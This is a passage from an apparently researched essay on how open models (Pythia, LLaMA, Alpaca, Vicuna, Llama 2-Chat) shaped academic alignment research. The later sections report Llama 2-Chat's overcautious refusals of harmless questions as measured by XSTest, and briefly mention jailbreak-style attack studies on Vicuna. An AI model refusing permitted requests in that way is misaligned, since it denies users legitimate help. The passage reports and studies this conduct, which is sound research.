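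These measurements also forecast memorisation better than prediction error alone, especially early in training and in larger models. A practical forecast would be harder. Half of the sequences in this sample were memorised, but only a small minority are in the Pile, so even an accurate classifier could raise many false alarms. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Eichin and colleagues took their memorised sequences from the list published with the 2023 forecasting study, and 10 to 20% of those they drew failed the same test on their own machines. They blame small numerical differences between computers, and question whether an exact match of 32 tokens is a sound definition of memorisation.

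### When do abilities appear?

Some abilities appear very early in training. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, gave Pythia models a short story in which Mary reads a list of three unrelated nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. A model that can retrieve the first list from the text should predict the second one well. The models began to do this after about 1 billion tokens, and all but the smallest were close to their final level by 4 billion, just over 1% of the way through training. Without Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints, a suite with one every 1,000 steps would have shown little more than the models' performance before and after this improvement.

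According to van der Wal and colleagues, a 2024 study by Curt Tigges and colleagues found that several kinds of attention head emerge in Pythia models of all sizes after between 2 billion and 10 billion tokens of training. They include the heads that copy a name to the output, which Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 study could describe only the finished mechanism, but Pythia's checkpoints let researchers find out when it formed and whether it formed at the same point in larger models.

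Other effects emerge slowly, and only in larger models. Biderman and colleagues asked the deduplicated models to multiply two numbers, and counted how often the first number had occurred in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least common tenths of these numbers, with four worked examples in the prompt.

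| Training step | 1.0 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The Pythia paper describes a phase change after step 65,000, when models with 2.8 billion parameters or more start to do better on arithmetic problems whose numbers appear often in the training data. Its own figures suggest a more gradual change, because the largest model's accuracy on common numbers was already 47 points higher than on rare ones by then. It is also unclear how much the absence of the effect in smaller models means, since models below 1 billion parameters rarely got the arithmetic right at all, which left little room for a gap. The larger models' results still suggest that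 much of what looks like skill at multiplication depends on having seen the particular numbers often.

### Would another training run give the same result?

All these findings come from one training run per model. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training text, so a different seed might have produced a different result. Biderman and colleagues had considered repeating the runs, but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

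To create the PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. Most runs developed similarly. Probes for grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places, began to improve around step 1,000 and had nearly reached their final accuracy by step 10,000.

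Bias appeared even earlier, between steps 100 and 1,000, when the models suddenly developed a strong preference for male words as they started to learn which pronouns agree with which nouns. Together with the pronoun experiment, this suggests that a bias can form in the first 1% of training and still be changed in the last 7%.

The runs agreed less closely on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how models that differed only in their seed answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. They used a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. The score settled at about 0.5, although the models were about equally accurate. A researcher who examines why one Pythia model gives a particular wrong answer may therefore be explaining an answer that a model with another seed would not give.

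Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters went badly, with sudden jumps in prediction error and worse final scores. The group summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and found that the two runs had departed from the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. Such an early warning would be valuable to anyone training a large model, but a reliable forecast of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which time most of the money has been spent. The method has also barely been tested, because there were only ten runs at that size and two of them supplied nearly all the variation.

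### What Pythia could not show

Researchers also used Pythia for work that didn't need its checkpoints. For example, the tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a small linear map for each layer of a model to turn that layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. Researchers can then see how the prediction changes from layer to layer, such as whether a right answer appears halfway through and is later replaced by a wrong one. This requires weights and activations from only one finished model, so GPT-2 or GPT-J would also work. Biderman and colleagues, in turn, gave Pythia separate matrices for reading tokens in and for producing predictions, partly because the work on the tuned lens suggested that this makes a model easier to interpret. Later groups trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia's activations and used its models in reward-model experiments,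 mostly because the models were small, open and well documented.

Studies of how training unfolds at different model sizes do meet all three conditions for dependence on a 2023 release. They needed weights, they needed a consistent series of checkpoints that no earlier model family had, and a university could run them. Their contribution to alignment is more debatable, since most of them concern privacy, bias or basic abilities rather than whether a model does what its developers intend.

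Pythia's models were also too weak for many questions about alignment. The largest model scored 31.8% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. It scored 22.4% on a test of logical reasoning, slightly worse than chance. As a subject for research on hidden knowledge, it is not much better than GPT-J was.

Pythia's training stopped before the stage at which a chat model gets its safety training. The checkpoints therefore record how a model learns grammar, facts and stereotypes from a large body of text, but not how it learns to refuse a request or to please the person asking. To study that, researchers would have to fine-tune Pythia into an assistant themselves, as with GPT-J, and save their own checkpoints.

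OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI first released in February 2024, comes closer to filling this gap. Like Pythia, it has public weights, training data, code and checkpoints. Its first 7-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, several times as many as Pythia, and the institute has also published chat versions together with their fine-tuning data. Researchers can therefore follow a behaviour from pre-training through the later stages of training that produce an assistant. Pythia is still better for comparing model sizes, because it comes in more sizes and every model in a set was trained on the same text in the same order. Eichin and colleagues were still using it in September 2026, partly because other researchers had already searched its training data for duplicates and listed the sequences that each model had memorised.

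## What did universities gain from LLaMA and its leak?

Pythia was fully open but too weak for many questions about alignment. Meta's LLaMA was much stronger at similar sizes, and Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, with academics first on its list of eligible applicants. A week after the announcement, an anonymous user posted the weights where anyone could download them. Academics could therefore apply for access before the leak, although people often credit the leak with opening language models to academia.

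### Small models, trained for longer

LLaMA has four versions, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. By their rule, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 200 billion tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) object in *LLaMA* that this rule ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A small model may need more training than a large one to reach the same quality, but it takes less compute each time somebody uses it. They found that their smallest model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens. They trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, compared with about 300 billion for each Pythia model.

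With the weights available, a university had to pay only to run LLaMA, not to train it. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 82,432 GPU-hours, equivalent to 14 months on a server with eight GPUs. The 65-billion-parameter version would have taken the same server more than 14 years.

The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects where guessing scores 25%. Each prompt included five worked examples before the question.

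| Model | Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes per weight | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 40 GB | 33.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 GB | 43.9% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 14 GB | 35.1% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 26 GB | 46.9% |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 66 GB | 57.8% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 130 GB | 63.4% |

The 13-billion version also beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues list both scores. GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, and OpenAI had a newer model, code-davinci-002, that scored 77.4% on MMLU. Still, a university could now run and modify a model of GPT-3's standard on a single GPU, whereas OPT, the earlier open model of that standard, needed at least five.

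LLaMA did not replace Pythia, because Meta did not publish the assembled training dataset or a series of checkpoints. Touvron and colleagues did list the public sources of the training text, two thirds of which came from the web archive CommonCrawl. LLaMA was a base model and had not been trained to refuse requests.

### The leak and the reaction to it

*Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 24 February 2023) offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society could apply, and Meta would decide case by case.

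On Friday 3 March, a download link for LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan and spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that the researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the copy Meta had distributed and found no difference. Results from experiments on the leaked weights therefore applied to LLaMA itself, and someone with the official copy could repeat the experiments.

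Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta also said it would continue open research.

At the same time, Meta tried to get copies removed from the main hosting sites. Hugging Face employee osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had asked for a page on that site to be removed. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about one repository. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in that repository's network because Meta's agent had alleged that most of the copies infringed too. These efforts made the files harder to find, but Meta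 couldn't recall the copies people already had.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst possible position because its model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried about what people might discover in a widely distributed model whose abilities nobody had fully explored.

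In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in response to the leak. They granted that a full copy of a model allows research and testing that closed systems make difficult, and that open models can keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they objected that a company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but cannot withdraw one that has leaked.

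The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a letter in which someone posing as a person's son begs for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. One would expect a base model to comply. Their stronger complaint was that they found no sign in the paper or its documentation that Meta had considered what would happen if the weights got out, which was easy to foresee.

The senators asked Meta, among other things, how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers instead of distributing the weights. The restricted environment resembles the access that Casper and colleagues later proposed for auditors. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that Zuckerberg declined to comment, beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Knowing how many researchers Meta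 had approved would make it much easier to judge how much academics depended on the leak.

### Alpaca

Ten days after the torrent appeared, a group at Stanford University published an assistant built on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Alpaca* that academics had struggled to study instruction-following models because no easily accessible model came close in capability to text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its API.

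Building one cheaply required a good base model and good examples to fine-tune it on. LLaMA was the base model. For the examples, the group started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They showed some of these pairs to text-davinci-003 and had it write more in the same style. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning then took three hours on eight 80 GB GPUs and cost less than $100. Meta had used about 3,400 times as many GPU-hours to train the base model.

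The five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which, on instructions such as writing an email or a social media post. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the group, who acknowledged that the test was small and not very varied. With only 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The test also covered only single requests, which suits a model that has learned the style of a good answer. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been for decades.

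Stanford put a demonstration online and soon closed it. The senators wrote that it had given incorrect and troubling answers, while Taori and colleagues cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Closing it did little to limit access to the method, because they had already published the data and the training recipe. They argued that academics needed both for controlled experiments, which change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

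### Vicuna

Vicuna followed on 30 March, from a team of students and academics at UC Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Unlike Alpaca's examples, many of these ran over several turns. The team therefore raised the maximum text length in training from 512 tokens to 2,048, and trained the model to predict only the chatbot's side of each conversation. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300. To keep the price down, the team rented spare capacity that the cloud provider could take back at any moment, and used software that resumed the job elsewhere.

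LMSYS used GPT-4 instead of people to judge Vicuna. For each of 80 questions, LMSYS gave GPT-4 Vicuna's answer and a rival model's, and GPT-4 scored both out of 10.

| Rival | Rival's total, out of 800 | Vicuna's total, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 583 | 704 |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's title claims 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on the last row, where Vicuna's total of 638 is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a modest gap in marks can hide a large gap in quality. Untuned LLaMA earned 74% of Vicuna's marks, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than nine questions in ten. Vicuna's total also varied from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging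 answers about coding and mathematics. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, which may be a more useful figure. Vicuna was still a large improvement on LLaMA, and it cost $300 to train.

### Publishing only the difference

Meta's licence did not let these groups hand LLaMA's weights to other people, and a fine-tuned copy consists mostly of what Meta had trained. Taori and colleagues asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights. The solution that several groups settled on was to subtract:

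Δ = W(fine-tuned) − W(LLaMA)

Stanford published Alpaca as the difference between its weights and LLaMA's. If a weight is 0.312 in LLaMA and 0.309 in Alpaca, the published file contains −0.003. Anyone who has LLaMA can add the two files together, weight by weight, to get Alpaca, but without LLaMA the 14 GB file is useless as a language model. LMSYS released the first version of Vicuna's weights the same way to comply with LLaMA's licence. According to the European Open Source AI Index, CarperAI's StableVicuna was also released as a difference.

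The two matrices that LoRA trains are also a weight difference, but a much smaller one. The 4.2 million numbers in the earlier LoRA example take about 8 MB at 2 bytes each, so a student could email a new assistant to any colleague who already had LLaMA.

Publishing only the difference between their model's weights and LLaMA's kept universities within the licence, but it did not restrict who could use the result. Adding the difference to the leaked files works just as well as adding it to Meta's official copy. In practice, the leak meant that anyone could turn a published difference into a working assistant, while the universities could say that they had distributed nothing of Meta's.

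### Borrowed refusals

OpenAI had trained both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT with RLHF. Stanford and LMSYS only trained LLaMA to predict what an OpenAI model had written, without training a reward model or collecting preferences. If ChatGPT had declined a request in one of the shared conversations, Vicuna learned to produce a similar refusal the same way it learned to produce a recipe or a line of code.

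The number of refusals in Vicuna's training data is hard to establish because LMSYS filtered out some conversations it considered inappropriate or low-quality and did not publish the rest. Alpaca's data is public, but its instructions were generated from 175 ordinary tasks, so text-davinci-003 probably refused few of them. Taori and colleagues said they had not designed adequate safety measures for Alpaca. LMSYS said much the same of Vicuna, and used OpenAI's moderation service to block inappropriate requests to its demo.

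These origins make Vicuna a poor subject for studying what RLHF changes inside a model. Vicuna may have learned the wording of a refusal without whatever ChatGPT uses to decide when to refuse, and outsiders couldn't compare the two because ChatGPT's weights were not available. The origins don't matter for measuring how often a chat model refuses, or how easily someone can talk it out of refusing, and many of the attack studies of 2023 used Vicuna.

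OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its output to develop competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research.

### Open substitutes

By early summer, researchers who wanted a model like LLaMA without Meta's restrictions had several to choose from. MosaicML released MPT-7B in early May. At about the same time, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at UC Berkeley published the first partly trained version of OpenLLaMA, which copied LLaMA's design and was trained on a public reconstruction of its dataset. They finished the 7-billion-parameter model in June. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon in late May in two sizes, 7 billion and 40 billion parameters.

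OpenLLaMA, MPT and Falcon were all available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence by the end of June 2023, and all had been trained on at least 1 trillion tokens. OpenLLaMA was the closest replacement for LLaMA, because code written for LLaMA also worked with it. None of the three filled the gap in research on refusals, since the chat versions of MPT and Falcon were also trained partly on ChatGPT's answers.

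### How much did the leak add?

Academics with Meta's approval could do everything that having the weights makes possible. The Stanford group appears to have had this approval. They thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and wrote to the company about publishing their own weights, which people using a pirated copy would be unlikely to do. Alpaca is therefore weak evidence that the leak enabled academic research, even though it came out after the torrent.

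The leak may have saved some academics time, but it is hard to say how much. Meta's policy had run for only a week when the torrent appeared, so nobody could observe how long applicants would otherwise have waited. The Decoder mentions numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta granted access without asking many questions. Anonymous comments are poor evidence, but if these were right, the wait was probably short. University researchers also had a reason to prefer the official copy, since Meta was telling hosting sites that the leaked one infringed its copyright.

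The leak made a much greater difference to people outside institutions. Hobbyists and independent researchers had little chance of approval because applicants had to state an affiliation, and many of them turned out to be good at making LLaMA run on cheap hardware. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists what happened between Saturday 11 March and the following Monday. The program llama.cpp ran the 7-billion-parameter version on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. The model fit in memory because llama.cpp stored each weight in 4 bits, which reduced the model to about 3.5 GB. Another programmer released a tool that installed LLaMA with a single command, and somebody got the model running on a phone.

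Universities also benefited from this work. A laboratory with one consumer graphics card could use the same compression, and a student could try an idea on a laptop before requesting server time. Software of this kind attracts contributors when it has many users, and both the software and the published differences would have had far fewer users if only approved researchers had held the weights.

But the advantage was temporary. Nine weeks after the torrent appeared, people without Meta's approval could legally download MPT-7B, which was roughly as good as the smallest LLaMA. Some of what Alpaca demonstrated didn't require LLaMA. In late March, the company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J, a model from 2021, on Alpaca's data and reported that it also began to follow instructions. LLaMA mattered most for studies that needed a strong base model on a single GPU, such as some of the later experiments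 on truthfulness. Meta had offered academics such a model before the leak, so the leak probably let them do this work weeks earlier and with better tools, but they would probably have done it without the leak.

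## Was Llama 2-Chat the first open RLHF assistant?

Two assistants from spring 2023, ChatGLM-6B and StableVicuna, have a better claim than Llama 2-Chat to be the first open ones trained with RLHF. Meta released Llama 2-Chat on 18 July 2023, along with Llama 2, the base models it was built on. Vicuna had learned its refusals by imitating ChatGPT, but Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on its own human feedback, including more than a million choices that annotators made between pairs of responses. Neither ChatGLM-6B nor StableVicuna came with safety training on Meta's scale, or with as full an account of that training.

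### The models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, all trained on 2 trillion tokens. Meta released base and chat versions of every size except the 34-billion one, which it held back because it had not had time to test it enough for harmful behaviour.

The largest Llama 2 base model scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The smallest scored 45.3%, ten points more than the LLaMA model of the same size. Unlike with LLaMA, Meta allowed commercial use, and research groups could publish complete fine-tuned models instead of weight differences.

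### Learning from written examples

Touvron and colleagues at Meta began with supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good answers. They first used public instruction data, but found much of it too uniform and poor in quality. They got better results by setting aside millions of these examples and using a much smaller set from their own annotators, which they stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. Annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer in each example, and the model learned to predict only the answer.

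Meta's researchers then compared 180 of the annotators' answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often as good. The quality of the annotators' writing varied widely, and a model trained on their answers learned to copy the bad ones too. Annotators were more consistent at choosing the better of two answers, and could recognise better answers than they could write. So Meta moved most of its annotation effort from writing answers to choosing between them.

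### Two reward models

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, and picked the better one. The annotator also rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately because a response can be helpful but unsafe, such as instructions for making a bomb.

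Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness had about 166,000. Meta needed new batches because its chat model kept improving, and a reward model trained only on an older version's responses might score a newer version's inaccurately. Latent Space's *Llama 2*, a podcast episode about the release, put the cost of the annotation at about $20 million, a rough outside estimate. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had to correct his own estimate by a factor of two in Interconnects' *Llama 2*.

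Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each started as a copy of a chat model, with the part that predicts the next token replaced by one that produces a single score. For every comparison, training minimised

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r_c is the score of the response the annotator chose, r_r is the score of the one they rejected, and m is a margin that depends on how much better the chosen response was.

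If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is −log σ(1), or 0.313. With a margin of 1, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693, the same as for two equal scores without a margin. The gap must grow to 2 points for the loss to fall back to 0.313. The margin is larger when annotators saw a larger difference between the responses and zero when they saw almost none, so it pushes the reward model to score clearly different responses further apart.

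The margin helped only a little. Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins for the helpfulness model, one with a margin of 1 for the clearest pairs and the other with a margin of 3. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the smaller margins and 80.7% with the larger ones, while accuracy on all pairs rose from 62.5% to about 63%.

The next table shows how often the finished reward models gave the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

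| How much better the annotator found the chosen response | Helpfulness model, on helpfulness pairs | Safety model, on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models steered the rest of the training, yet their overall accuracy was below 65%. This may be partly because people also disagree about responses of similar quality, and such pairs became more common as the chat model improved. GPT-4's overall accuracy on the same test was lower, at 58.6% for helpfulness and 58.1% for safety. The results also support training two reward models. On helpfulness pairs with a clear winner, the safety model was right 64.6% of the time, 16 points less often than the helpfulness model.

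### From scores to behaviour

Meta used the reward models in two ways. One was rejection sampling, in which the chat model writes several responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the chat model on the best one. Meta did this for several rounds, collecting new comparisons in between. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Up to then, Meta had trained each version only on the best responses from the version before it. When it added the best responses from all earlier versions, the problem went away.

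Meta applied rejection sampling only to the 70-billion-parameter model, then trained the smaller models on the selected responses. The 7-billion-parameter model, the easiest for a university to run, therefore learned part of its behaviour by imitation, as Vicuna had. Unlike with Vicuna, researchers could download the model it imitated.

For the final version, Meta added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The model writes one response to a prompt, receives a score, and adjusts its weights slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward was

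R = score − β × D,

where D measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those it had before PPO. With β at 0.01, the value Meta used for its two smaller models, a D of 10 lowers the reward by 0.1. Without this penalty, a model may drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly and people dislike.

The score came from the safety model if Meta had marked the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety model rated the response below 0.15. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model. In a test, the 0.15 threshold flagged only 55% of unsafe responses, though 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. So the helpfulness model would quite often have scored unsafe responses to prompts that Meta hadn't marked.

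### Training the model to refuse

Annotators also wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour, and safe answers to them. After a few thousand such examples, the model was writing safe responses that were often more detailed than the annotators' own, and Meta switched to having annotators compare responses. Touvron and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, wrote a plea from a traveller who had been robbed, while the final version refused and explained why.

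The last technique, safety context distillation, trains a model to behave as if its prompt included a safety instruction. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt and recorded the response. It then fine-tuned the model to give that response to the prompt alone. This improved bad responses but could make good ones vague, because the model gave the instruction too much weight. Meta therefore kept a new response only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

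To find out whether safety training made the model less helpful, Touvron and colleagues trained six versions with the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose steadily with the amount of safety data, and average helpfulness scores stayed the same. However, Meta's own reward models assigned the scores, and an average may not reveal a problem that affects only a few kinds of prompt.

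### How safe was the result?

More than 350 people tried to make the models misbehave during development. Over several rounds of testing, the number of prompts that produced a violation from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

For the main evaluation, Meta gave Llama 2-Chat and several rivals about 2,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Every size of Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than ChatGPT and Falcon, and MPT and Vicuna did worse. All the models tended to do worse in multi-turn conversations than on single requests.

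Touvron and colleagues warn that these results depend on their choice of prompts, the raters' judgement, and content standards that probably favour their own model. The measure can also make a model look safer because its answers are short. Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat each broke the rules on roughly 4% of prompts, but Falcon usually wrote only a sentence or two, which gave it less opportunity to break them and was rarely much help. Meta tested the models only in English.

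Raters compared helpfulness separately, on about 4,000 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so the two were about even. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. To check for this, Meta used a classifier to detect refusals and found that Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in its helpfulness tests. The model refused a far larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta's researchers had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

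In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the problem from outside Meta. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types of resemblance. One asks where to buy a can of coke, and another asks how to build a weapon in Minecraft. They also changed the safe questions slightly to make 200 unsafe ones, so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. People read every response, because refusals take too many forms for a program to detect reliably.

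| Model | Safe questions refused | Safe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion, with Meta's system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion, without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, without a system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A partial refusal might say that killing time is harmful and then suggest ways to pass the time at an airport. Mistral's low refusal figures are unimpressive because it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model. GPT-4 refused few safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones.

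A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation. Meta used one to instruct Llama 2-Chat to be helpful but avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. The model fully or partly refused 60% of the safe questions with this prompt and 30% without it. Meta dropped the prompt after Röttger and colleagues published an early version of their results and others made similar complaints. Two groups using the same weights could therefore report very different refusal rates for Llama 2-Chat, depending on whether they had kept the system prompt.

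These figures don't contradict Meta's 0.05%. Röttger and colleagues chose questions near the border between safe and unsafe, and few ordinary requests are that close to it. XSTest measures how well a model tells safe from unsafe in these borderline cases, but not how often it will mistakenly refuse its users' requests.

Röttger and colleagues think that Llama 2-Chat reacts too strongly to particular words, and the pattern of refusals mostly fits this explanation. But when they asked about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty, the model replied that it would not give advice on harming people in a video game or in real life. It had apparently recognized that the question was about a game and refused anyway. The text of a refusal can't show whether the model misunderstood the request or understood it and applied too strict a rule. Researchers might be able to find out from the model's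 activations. XSTest itself didn't require access to weights, and Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4 through the API.

### The earlier candidates

OpenAI released models trained on human preferences in 2019 and 2020, but these continued or summarised text and were not assistants. The serious alternatives to Llama 2-Chat as the first open RLHF assistant date from March and April 2023.

ChatGLM-6B, a chat model in Chinese and English from a group at Tsinghua University, appeared in March 2023. According to Hugging Face's *ChatGLM-6B* page, the developers used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the model can run on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory if its weights are stored at 4 bits each. They opened the weights fully to academic researchers. If this is accurate, ChatGLM-6B was an open RLHF assistant four months before Llama 2-Chat. But the developers don't seem to have published an account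 of their human feedback that year comparable to Meta's, so it is hard to judge how much RLHF contributed.

StackLLaMA followed in early April. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama-se-rl-peft* that they fine-tuned LLaMA on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where users vote on each other's answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train it to produce answers that users would have rated highly. They used the votes instead of hired annotators because human feedback is complex and expensive to collect, according to *StackLlama*, a guide to the project. The model was meant as a demonstration and answered technical questions. Its training followed the steps of RLHF, but it was hardly a general assistant, and its developers describe no safety training.

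The volunteer project OpenAssistant mattered more for its data than for a model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) released a dataset of conversations written and rated by people, with 161,443 messages in 35 languages, so that groups without a company's budget could work on alignment.

StableVicuna, which used that data, has the strongest claim to being first. Stability AI announced it on 28 April as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. Its developers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna further, trained a reward model on three public datasets totalling about 517,000 preferences, and finished with PPO. Of those preferences, 160,800 came from Anthropic's work on helpfulness and harmlessness, so at least some of the training data came from people choosing the less harmful response. StableVicuna was also good for its time. More than a year later, Interconnects'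 *RLHF roundup* described a new group of PPO-trained models as the first decent ones in a long while, perhaps since StableVicuna.

| | ChatGLM-6B | StackLLaMA | StableVicuna | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2023 | March | April | April | July |
| Parameters | 6.2 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 7, 13 and 70 billion |
| Source of preferences | Human feedback, little detail | Votes on Stack Exchange | 517,000 public preferences | 1.4 million of Meta's own, plus public ones |
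| Safety training | Unclear | None described | Harmlessness preferences from Anthropic | Examples, comparisons, a separate reward model and context distillation |

By release date, then, Llama 2-Chat was not the first. Its stronger claim is that its preference data compared its own responses. Meta's annotators made these comparisons week after week, and many of them deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Two thirds of StableVicuna's preference data came from a dataset of online forum posts, and none of it compared StableVicuna's own responses. StableVicuna had also inherited habits from ChatGPT through Vicuna, so a researcher studying one of its refusals would not know whether RLHF or imitation had produced it.

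Llama 2-Chat was the first of these assistants to combine RLHF on a large amount of its developers' own human data, dedicated safety training, and a detailed public description of both. For research on how safety training works, that combination mattered more than which assistant came first. Llama 2-Chat differed from the earlier assistants only in degree, though, and a group that wanted to study PPO and refusals in May 2023 could have started with StableVicuna.

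The word "open" also needs qualification. Lambert changed the title of his newsletter the day after the release because he did not consider Llama 2 truly open source.

### What outsiders could inspect

Meta released six sets of weights, some example code and a guide to responsible use. It withheld the preference comparisons, both reward models and the intermediate checkpoints, including the first four RLHF versions. The *Llama 2* paper was detailed but left gaps. A reader asked several questions about the reinforcement learning on the paper's Hugging Face page, and one of its authors answered.

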